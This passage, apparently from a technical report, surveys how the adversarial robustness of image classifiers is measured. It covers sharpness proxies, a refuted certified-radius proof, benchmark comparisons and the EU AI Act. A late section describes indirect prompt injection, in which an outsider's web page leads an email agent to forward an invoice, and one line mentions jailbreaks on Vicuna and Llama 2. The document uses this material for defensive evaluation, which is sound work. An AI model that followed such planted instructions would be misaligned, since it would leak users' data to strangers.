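average sharpness under attack = mean over random v of R(w + v) − R(w)

They limit v in each layer to half the norm of that layer's weights, so enlarging a layer doesn't make the network appear flatter. They also attack the network again after each weight change, because adversarial examples made for the original weights might not be the most damaging for the new weights.

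Average sharpness under attack had a correlation of 0.85 with the test loss under attack, so flatter networks were more robust by that measure. For a worst-case version, which searches for the most damaging weights and inputs together, the correlation was 0.54. Sharpness also rose during training as robust overfitting set in. Six of their 19 training methods gave these results:

| Method | Average sharpness under attack | Accuracy under attack, full training | Accuracy under attack, early stopping |
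|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| SiLU activation function | 1.71 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |

Sharpness was measured after full training. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest of the 19 networks but ranked only tenth in accuracy under attack. SiLU produced the sharpest, yet with early stopping it beat Entropy-SGD by three points. Sharpness at the end of training therefore seems to reflect mainly how much robust overfitting has occurred, and it poorly predicts how well a method works with early stopping.

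The correlation of 0.85 is also with loss, not accuracy. With ten labels, a network that gives each label the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found that when the loss is above that level, lowering it mostly makes wrong predictions less confident and hardly improves accuracy.

The two studies differ in several ways that help explain their conclusions:

| | Kim and colleagues | Stutz and colleagues |
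|---|---|---|
| Loss whose flatness they measured | Mostly clean loss, sometimes loss under attack | Loss under attack |
| Main quantity to predict | Gap in error under attack | Test loss under attack |
| Images used to compute flatness | Training | Mainly test |
| Networks | Three architectures, some undefended, with and without early stopping | Mostly ResNet-18, all adversarially trained, mostly without early stopping |

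Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to track robustness, so the near-zero correlation for clean sharpness doesn't contradict them.

Kim and colleagues also tested the average sharpness under attack. Flatter networks were more accurate on attacked test images (correlation −0.42), which agrees with Stutz and colleagues. But they also had larger gaps (correlation −0.36), whereas Stutz and colleagues found smaller ones. The mix of networks explains part of this disagreement, because the correlation with the gap shrank to −0.15 among networks with low loss on attacked training images. Together, the studies suggest that flatness under attack is a moderate sign of robustness but an unreliable sign of a small gap.

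Recent papers often state the connection more broadly. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes the shape of the loss around the weights as strongly correlated with robust generalisation. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also treats flat minima as correlated with robust generalisation, but notes that the Hessian trace can mislead when positive and negative curvatures cancel.

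Both papers refer to adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that applies SAM's idea to the loss on adversarial examples. In the results above, it improved accuracy under attack by 8.5 points with full training but by only 1.0 point with early stopping. It may still be worth using, but most of its benefit came from preventing overfitting, which early stopping also does.

Measuring flatness under attack takes more computation than measuring accuracy under attack. Stutz and colleagues averaged over ten weight changes, each with its own attack on the images. A developer who can run those attacks could instead use the same computation to run stronger attacks on the actual network.

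### From an input change to a weight change

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a paper later published at the ICLR conference in 2026, tried to derive a guarantee for individual inputs from flatness. They divide the network into a last layer, with weights w, and the earlier layers, which turn an input x into features φ(x). Their argument converts an attack on the input into a change in w:

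1. The attacker moves the input by at most δ. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, the features move by at most Lδ.
2. If the features have length at least r, they move by a fraction Δ of their own length, where Δ is at most Lδ/r. The new features can be written as φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation or reflection.
3. The last layer then computes w(φ + ΔAφ) = (w + ΔwA)φ. The scores are the same as if the input had stayed fixed and the weights had changed by ΔwA.

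For example, with L = 2, r = 10 and δ = 0.5, Δ is at most 0.1, so the attack has the same effect as some change of up to 10% in the last layer's weights. If the loss is flat around those weights, it should also be stable around the input.

To measure flatness, they use an upper bound on the relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues. They call this bound relative sharpness. For one input and the cross-entropy loss, it is

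κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · (sum over labels j of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability of label j. The last factor falls as the network becomes more confident. With two labels, it is 0.5 when both are equally likely, 0.18 when one has a probability of 0.9, and 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99.

For a network at a minimum of the loss, Walter and colleagues claim that a change of at most δ raises the loss by no more than

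L²δ²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

where k is the number of labels and m the number of features. To get a robust radius, they set this expression equal to the permitted rise in loss, t, and solve for δ. If we ignore the cubic term, the radius is (r/L)√(2t/κ), so dividing the sharpness by four doubles it. (They state that the radius scales with the cube root of 1/κ, but that comes from an algebra mistake in which they divide the equation by the wrong coefficient.) The cubic term keeps the radius finite even when κ is zero. They present the result as an account of how sharpness matters, not as a practically tight guarantee.

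### Rescaling the last layer

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s without retraining. A larger s makes predictions more confident, which lowers the relative sharpness. They followed a weak attack on a ResNet-18 and found that the loss rose much less along the attack's path when s was larger. At s = 50, the loss for one example image stayed almost constant over much of the path and then rose sharply.

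As in the earlier examples of rescaling, the same label still wins. The 100-input classifier shows the same pattern in its loss when all its weights grow by a factor of 50:

| Change to every input | Label | Loss with weights of 0.1 | Loss with weights of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | 0.474 | almost 0 |
| Down by 0.04 | correct | 0.644 | 0.007 |
| Down by 0.06 | wrong | 0.744 | 5.007 |

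The larger weights make the loss more stable as long as the label is correct, but both classifiers fail at the same distance. The rescaling experiment is therefore evidence about loss stability, not robust accuracy.

Walter and colleagues confirmed this with a standard PGD attack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% for the original network to 93% at s = 100, the same as its clean accuracy. But every adversarial example made for the original network also fooled the rescaled networks. Rescaling had only masked the gradients, as in Atzmon and colleagues' model, and true robust accuracy was still 0%.

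### Flat regions where the network is wrong

The formula for κ contains the network's probabilities but not the correct label, so a confident mistake can be as flat as a confident correct answer. With two labels, the confidence factor is 0.02 whether the correct label's probability is 0.99 or 0.01.

When Walter and colleagues tracked PGD attacks at 8/255, relative sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then dropped almost to zero as the loss kept rising. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call "uncanny valleys", a term they had used in *The Uncanny Valley* (2024). Some jailbreak attempts on the language models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco showed a similar rise and fall.

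Low sharpness at an input is therefore no evidence that its label is correct. In a preliminary test, Walter and colleagues used sharpness to separate clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about this detector could look for adversarial examples with ordinary sharpness, for instance by stopping soon after the label flips. Walter and colleagues did not test such an adaptive attack.

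### The missing first-order term

In September 2026, Opazo's *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* showed that the claimed radius is wrong. When an input changes slightly, the loss changes by a first-order term, the gradient times the change, plus smaller terms for curvature. Walter and colleagues drop the first-order term from their derivation because the network is at a minimum. But at a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient over the training examples has to be zero, and individual examples can have large gradients that cancel out.

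Omitting the first-order term matters most for small changes, because halving a change halves that term but divides the quadratic term by four. If an example's gradient isn't zero, no expression with only quadratic and cubic terms can bound the rise in loss for every small change.

Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all with the input x = 1. Two have label 1 and the other has label 0. The network has one weight per label and uses x as its only feature. Weights of 0 for label 0 and ln 2 for label 1 give label 1 a probability of 2/3, which matches its frequency and minimises the training loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two weights is −1/3 for each point with label 1 and +2/3 for the point with label 0. These gradients add up to zero, although none of them is zero.

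If an attacker moves a point with label 1 from x = 1 to x = 0.99, the loss rises by 0.00232. The published expression allows a rise of at most 0.0000110, so the actual rise is more than 210 times the bound. For a tolerance of t = 0.0001, the expression certifies a radius of 0.0299. The move of 0.01 is well inside that radius but raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

The move doesn't change the predicted label, which would require x to fall below zero. The counterexample refutes the guarantee that Walter and colleagues stated, which is about loss.

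### Equivalent networks with different sharpness

Opazo found another defect, which comes from softmax, the function that converts scores to probabilities. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every label's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes ‖w‖² and therefore κ.

In the three-point example, changing the weights from 0 and 0.693 to 10 and 10.693 would leave every prediction the same but make κ about 446 times as large. The radius therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights down. This doesn't by itself make a certificate false, since a larger κ only shrinks the radius.

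Subtracting the average weight vector from each label's weights before computing κ fixes this problem and gives the lowest value that any such shift can produce. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the original κ, computed from the weights as stored, was at most 12% above this value. Setting one label's weights to zero, a standard convention in statistics, roughly doubled κ.

Networks that make identical predictions can have very different values of κ, and this matters more when developers use κ as a training penalty. Opazo took pairs of networks that made identical predictions but had κ values differing by a factor of 100, and trained both for one step with this penalty. In all five pairs of ResNets, at least one predicted probability then differed by 0.99 or more between the two networks. With the centred version of κ, the predictions still matched to within rounding error.

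### A bound that keeps the gradient

Opazo also derived a valid bound. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels. For any change d to the features,

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + D² · ‖d‖² / 8

Neither g nor D changes when the same vector is added to every label's weights. Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance t gives the certified radius

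2t / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²t/2))

In the three-point example, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is 0.693 for a point with label 1. With t = 0.0001, the radius is 0.00043, about 70 times smaller than the published one. The bound can also certify a label, because a loss below ln 2 means the correct label has a probability above one half. The loss starts at 0.405, so it can rise by 0.288 before reaching ln 2. This gives a certified radius of 0.99, while the true distance to the boundary is 1.

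In a deep network, the radius applies to the features. To convert it to an input radius, an evaluator has to divide by a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, which is hard to bound tightly.

Opazo tested both bounds on five CIFAR-10 ResNets with 2,048 test images each, moving the last layer's input features in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

| Feature change, as a share of feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the κ term | Median ratio of the omitted term to the κ term | Median ratio of the repaired bound to the actual rise |
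|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in every case but became loose for larger changes. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius from the κ term alone was too large in 24% of cases. These tests show that the missing term matters in trained networks as well as in a constructed example. They don't measure how robust the networks are to changes in the image itself.

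### Which findings survive

The refutation invalidates the certified radius and the proof that flatness guarantees stability around an input. It doesn't affect the attack experiments of Walter and colleagues, which measured losses and labels directly. In those experiments, adversarial examples ended up in flat regions, and rescaling masked gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

The formula for κ also remains an upper bound on relative flatness, though a loose one. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, Opazo found that even the centred version was more than 100 times the exact value.

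The link between flatness and loss stability is now only empirical, and the rescaling experiment can't establish its cause. At a correctly classified input, a large enough s shrinks the gradient of the loss as well as its curvature, so the stability may come from the smaller gradient. A comparison with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 also counts against using curvature to choose a network. Walter and colleagues report a Hessian trace of about 1.0 for that network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The ordinary network was flatter but less robust, since its labels stayed constant over a much smaller radius.

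## From a threat model to a set of metrics

Sharpness and the complexity measures are poor predictors of robustness to an attacker, so a developer who worries about attacks has to test the model by running attacks on it. Large comparisons of models show that a model that does well on one direct measurement also does well on another only when the two threats are closely related, which makes evaluation more complicated.

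### Whether one good score predicts another

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five properties of more than 500 image classifiers. The classifiers worked on wildlife photographs (iWildCam), satellite images (FMoW) or tissue slides (Camelyon17). The properties were:

- accuracy on new images from the training source
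- robustness to shift, which is accuracy on shifted images divided by clean accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and one set of mild corruptions
- robustness to attack, which is accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 3/255 divided by clean accuracy
- calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its share of correct answers
- detection of inputs from outside the task, such as a satellite image sent to a wildlife classifier

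Of the 30 r² values, one for each of ten pairs of properties on each of three tasks, 24 were below 0.2 and the largest was 0.37. Robustness to shift and robustness to attack were almost uncorrelated, with an r² of at most 0.02 on every task.

Part of this independence comes from the method, because dividing by clean accuracy removes much of what clean accuracy would have predicted. Without the division, shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy on the wildlife and satellite images, as in earlier work on "accuracy on the line". Corso and colleagues also subtracted the average for each family of training methods before computing the correlations. The correlations therefore describe models trained in similar ways and leave out differences between families, such as those between adversarial and ordinary training.

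Some training choices improved several properties at once. Corso and colleagues averaged the five properties into a score from 0 to 1. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, raised the best score by an average of 0.12 and improved everything except the detection of outside inputs. Fine-tuning large pre-trained models and augmenting the training images each added about 0.08. These gains are differences between the best model of each type and the best ordinary one, and each ensemble was already the best of 50 on validation data, so a typical model would gain less. The paper reports that augmentation improved calibration most, although CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that funded the work, describes it as helping only with shift.

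Only adversarial training consistently improved accuracy under attack by a large amount, but on the wildlife images it lowered both clean accuracy and robustness to shift. Training methods designed for shifts between groups didn't consistently help even with shift.

Attacks and shifts can also occur together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 adversarially trained models on this combination. They attacked images from 23 shifted datasets, comprising 15 kinds of corruption and eight new collections of pictures. Separately, they ran six attacks that differed from those used in training on the ordinary test images. They then checked how well ordinary robust accuracy, measured on familiar images with the familiar attack, predicted each result:

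| What changed from the ordinary test | How well ordinary robust accuracy predicted the result |
|---|---|
| The images, for most shifts | r² above 0.9 |
| The images, for noise, fog, contrast and a few others | less well |
| The attack's ε or norm | r² above 0.7 |
| The attack, to recolouring | well |
| The attack, to slight warping of the image | r² near 0 on CIFAR-10 |
| The attack, to changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity | poorly, with r² near 0 for one of two such attacks on CIFAR-10 |

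A developer can therefore use ordinary robust accuracy to forecast the same attack's effect on many kinds of shifted images, but not to forecast resistance to warping. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points under dataset shift. If the fitted line continued, a model with perfect robust accuracy on familiar images would reach only 66% on shifted images for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These are long extrapolations, because no model is close to perfect robust accuracy.

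Even when the correlation across hundreds of models is high, predictions for a single model can be far off. A model by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli ranked 22nd on the ordinary test but 57th on the average of the new ones, partly because Gaussian noise cut its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of nine across models. A model by Pang and co-workers rose from 70th to third because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks unusually well. For the shifts with weaker correlations, Li and colleagues found that the exceptions were mostly strong models, which a developer is likely to be choosing between.

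Accuracy without an attack was a poor guide to accuracy with one. The top model on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images had 96.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on shifted ones. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 1.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

### Combining the scores into one

Since the measures disagree, some researchers combine them. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) tests a classifier on clean, corrupted and attacked images, on objects outside its known classes, and on unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels. The classifier may reject any image if its confidence is below a threshold. Spratling sets this threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

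One rule then applies to all five types. Accepting an image counts as correct if the label is right, and rejecting it counts as correct if the label would have been wrong. For an image from an unknown class, only rejection is correct. The final score is the average over the five types. Three ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave these percentages of correct decisions:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown objects | Unrecognisable | Average |
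|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix augmentation | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |

The wider range of tests shows that the adversarially trained network accepted most of the unrecognisable images, a weakness that robust accuracy alone would miss. So did leading RobustBench models. The top CIFAR-100 model for ℓ∞ attacks made the wrong decision on 94% of unrecognisable images. Spratling concludes that much of the work on adversarial robustness may have been wasted. That goes too far, since someone who wants to get a particular picture past a filter gains nothing by uploading scrambled pixels. But the criticism is fair for any system where an attacker benefits from a confident label on a meaningless image.

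The average ranks PixMix first, although its robust accuracy was 0.0% under the usual ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 with no option to reject. The average weights all five types equally, so attacks count for 20% of the score. If attacks instead had a weight of w and the other four types shared the rest equally, adversarial training would overtake PixMix once w exceeded about 35%. Whether attacks should count for 20% or 40% depends on the application and cannot be determined from the test results.

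An average is also appropriate only if nobody controls which type of image arrives. If an attacker can choose the type, the relevant figure is the one in the lowest column, which is 5.6% for PixMix and 13.3% for adversarial training, so neither network would be acceptable.

The rejection threshold affects the ranking too. When Spratling raised the share of accepted clean images from 95% to 99%, PixMix stayed first of the five training methods tested, but ordinary training fell from third to last, in a near tie with adversarial training. The benchmark also used standard attacks, designed to change the label without regard to the rejection rule. An attacker who aimed for confident mistakes might do more damage than these attacks did.

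Another problem with Corso and colleagues' score is that it combines different units. Reducing the average calibration error by five percentage points adds as much to the score as retaining another tenth of clean accuracy under attack. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, can improve calibration without changing any predicted label. A developer could therefore raise the combined score without correcting any misclassifications. They acknowledge that the application should determine the weights, but use equal weights throughout.

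Combined scores are useful for a first look at many models, particularly if they draw attention to a property nobody thought to test, but the decision to deploy a model should rest on the separate figures behind them.

### Five steps from threat to figures

An evaluator can choose those figures as follows:

1. State what may change, by how much, and who or what chooses the change. For an attacker, include the goal, the knowledge and the number of attempts. Set the required performance before seeing any results.
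2. Make the change and count the errors. Use the worst result for each input if an adversary chooses the change, the average if chance does, and performance under the new conditions if circumstance does.
3. Add a bound from the other side if one exists, such as certified accuracy next to accuracy under attack. For an average over random samples, a confidence interval gives both limits.
4. Report performance on unaltered inputs next to the result, for the same model with the same settings and safeguards.
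5. Use a proxy only if it has predicted the direct measurement for this threat.

The fourth step guards against models that are stable but useless, such as one that gives every image the same label. Reporting both figures for the same version also prevents a developer from quoting the clean accuracy of an ordinary network alongside the robustness of a smoothed or heavily guarded one.

Developers should validate a proxy on models similar to the candidates, and use it only if it does better than a small direct measurement, such as labelling a few hundred images. Li and colleagues had to run 80 rounds of attack on each model, so they replaced AutoAttack with a method about 32 times faster, after checking that the two gave similar results. If developers start training models to score well on a proxy, they need to validate it again, because the models may score better without becoming more robust.

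| Threat model | Direct measure | Possible proxy, once validated | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary edits each input within ε | Robust accuracy under standard and adapted attacks, with certified accuracy where available | A faster attack that gives similar results | Treating a failed attack as proof |
| An adversary makes any edit that preserves the content | Share of inputs still handled correctly after every edit tried | None established for all such edits | Relying on robust accuracy at 8/255 |
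| Chance adds noise to inputs | Failure probability under the measured noise | Simulated noise that matches recordings from the device | Testing independent pixel noise when real errors affect the whole image |
| The data source changes | Accuracy on labelled data from the new source | Label-free estimates checked against a labelled sample | Assuming that robustness to synthetic corruptions will carry over |
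| The mix of known groups changes | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the new mix, if each group stays the same | Reporting only the overall average |
| New examples come from the same source | Held-out accuracy | A complexity measure that ranks similar networks correctly | Treating a small weight norm as a guarantee |
| Chance disturbs the weights | Average accuracy of noisy copies of the network | Sharpness, among networks with the same training configuration | Comparing sharpness across different training methods |
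| An adversary repeatedly attacks a language model | Share of goals reached within k attempts | Extrapolation from fewer attempts with the same attack, model and judge | Reporting only success per attempt |
| Users reword their questions | Average accuracy over wordings, and share of questions correct in all of them | Accuracy on the original wording, for ranking models | Reporting consistency without accuracy |

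### An image filter facing uploaders

Suppose a website blocks certain kinds of pictures, and some uploaders alter banned pictures to get them through. They can try many times but see only whether each upload succeeds. The picture has to remain recognisable to its audience but doesn't have to look untouched, so uploaders can crop, mirror, warp or recolour it, or put text across it. They benefit only when the filter classifies a banned picture as allowed.

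The main figure to report is the share of banned pictures that the filter blocks in every version tried, along with the list of edits and the number of attempts. Testing each edit separately can make the filter look much more robust than it is. If ten edits each get 5% of banned pictures past the filter, an uploader who tries all ten gets 5% through if the edits all work on the same pictures, but 50% if each edit works on different ones.

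The tests should include attacks that use only the filter's yes-or-no answers, and altered pictures that have already fooled a public model. People trying to beat the filter may find edits that weren't tested, so the measured block rate is an upper bound on the rate against the best uploader. A certificate for small pixel changes would give a lower bound for only a small part of this threat.

The second figure is the share of allowed pictures that the filter blocks at the same threshold. If one upload in 1,000 is banned and the filter blocks 1% of allowed pictures, it blocks about ten allowed pictures for every banned one uploaded. Tightening the threshold may improve the first figure only by making the second worse.

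Robust accuracy at 8/255 from a public leaderboard is the wrong metric here, because in the tests by Li and colleagues this kind of robustness hardly predicted resistance to warping. A high value is therefore little reassurance, but a low value is still a useful warning, since uploaders can make small pixel changes too.

### A medical classifier at another hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to use a tumour classifier that was trained on tissue slides from elsewhere. The equipment, the staining of the slides and the mix of patients may differ, but nobody is choosing slides to fool the classifier. CSET notes that deliberate tampering is typically less relevant to medical imaging than to content moderation. Accuracy under attack is therefore a lower priority, unless someone has both a motive to alter slides and the access to do it.

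The hospital should measure sensitivity, the share of tumour slides that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of healthy slides that it clears. It should calculate both from labelled slides at the new hospital and report them alongside the figures from the original hospitals. Accuracy alone can mislead because tumours may be rare. If 5% of slides contain a tumour, a classifier that never reports one is 95% accurate.

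Because tumours are rare, a random sample must also be larger to measure sensitivity precisely. Among 400 random slides, about 20 would contain tumours, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. With 200 tumour slides, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. The hospital can collect extra tumour slides to measure sensitivity, but it should measure calibration on a random sample, because adding tumour slides changes how often each prediction is correct.

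Calibration matters if doctors use the classifier's probabilities to decide which slides to examine first. In CSET's example, if a model gives each image in a group less than a 1% chance of containing a tumour, fewer than 1% of those images should contain one. If the hospital checks 300 random slides from this group and finds no tumours, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. Separate results for each scanner and patient group would show whether the classifier fails seriously on any of them despite a good average. The hospital should also test whether the classifier flags kinds of tumour it was never trained on.

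Accuracy on held-out slides from the original hospitals is the wrong metric here, even though it is already available and a very large sample may make it look precise. Among the tissue classifiers that Corso and colleagues tested, accuracy on shifted slides varied widely and didn't closely follow accuracy on familiar ones. Calibration on familiar slides was no better a guide to calibration on shifted ones.

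### An agent that reads untrusted documents

One example is an AI agent that reads a user's email and the web pages linked in it, and can send messages. The threat is indirect prompt injection by an outsider who can't edit the user's request but can practise attacks on another copy of the agent and plant many documents.

The evaluator should use an attacker that adapts to the agent and its safeguards, and report the share of attempts that succeed, the share of goals achieved within a stated number of attempts, and the highest success rate for any single scenario. Where possible, a program rather than a language-model judge should check whether the agent carried out the harmful action.

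For an agent, the counterpart of clean accuracy is the share of ordinary tasks it completes with the safeguards on. An agent that ignores every document would resist all hidden instructions but couldn't do its job. The evaluator should measure task completion with both harmless documents and documents that contain an attack, because an agent may avoid the harmful action but still abandon the user's task.

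If every attempt fails, the evaluator should still report the number of attempts. Even after 3,000 independent failures, the attack's success rate could be about 0.1%, and a better attack might succeed more often.

Restricting the agent's permissions can guarantee a limit on what an attacker can make it do, which testing can't. If an agent has no means of making payments, directly or through another program, hidden text can't cause it to make one. The report should therefore list every action available to the agent while it handles untrusted material.

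The rate at which the model refuses harmful requests from users is the wrong metric for this threat model, because the user is the victim and the hidden instruction may look harmless. Forwarding an invoice is reasonable when the user asks for it, but it is a leak when the instruction comes from a stranger's web page. A model could refuse every request for dangerous information and still follow the web page's instruction to forward the invoice.

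### Official standards and legal requirements

The main official documents on robustness don't prescribe a metric or pass mark that suits all three systems. ISO/IEC (2021), the first part of the 24029 series on neural network robustness, is a technical report that gives background and methods. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish.

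Its workflow is more practical. The evaluator states the goals, metrics and decision criteria, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system met the goals. If it didn't, the evaluator returns to an earlier step. ISO/IEC divides the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials, and describes them as partial indicators to use in combination. Part 2 of the series covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

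NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. This makes it a good checklist for writing a threat model, but it doesn't set a required score. NIST's separate risk management framework defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". CSET quotes this definition and points out that someone still has to decide which circumstances are relevant.

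Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The article also calls for resilience to errors and faults and, where appropriate, measures against attacks such as poisoned data and adversarial examples. It does not specify a perturbation size or test set.

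These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The later date covers medical devices, so it would probably apply to the tumour classifier. The earlier date would apply to an agent that screens job applications. An ordinary upload filter isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses.

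European standards are meant to turn Article 15 into more specific requirements. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with it meets the corresponding legal requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, planned to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

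Work on robustness is behind that schedule. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists a standard for quality management as published and one for cybersecurity as a draft. The standards bodies had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together but later split them. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness. Developers therefore have no finished European standard for meeting the robustness requirement.

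CSET argues against a single specification or test procedure for reliability because the properties that matter differ between uses. A useful standard could instead require providers to state the threat model, justify the measurements and publish the results separately. Providers can start doing this before the standard is ready.
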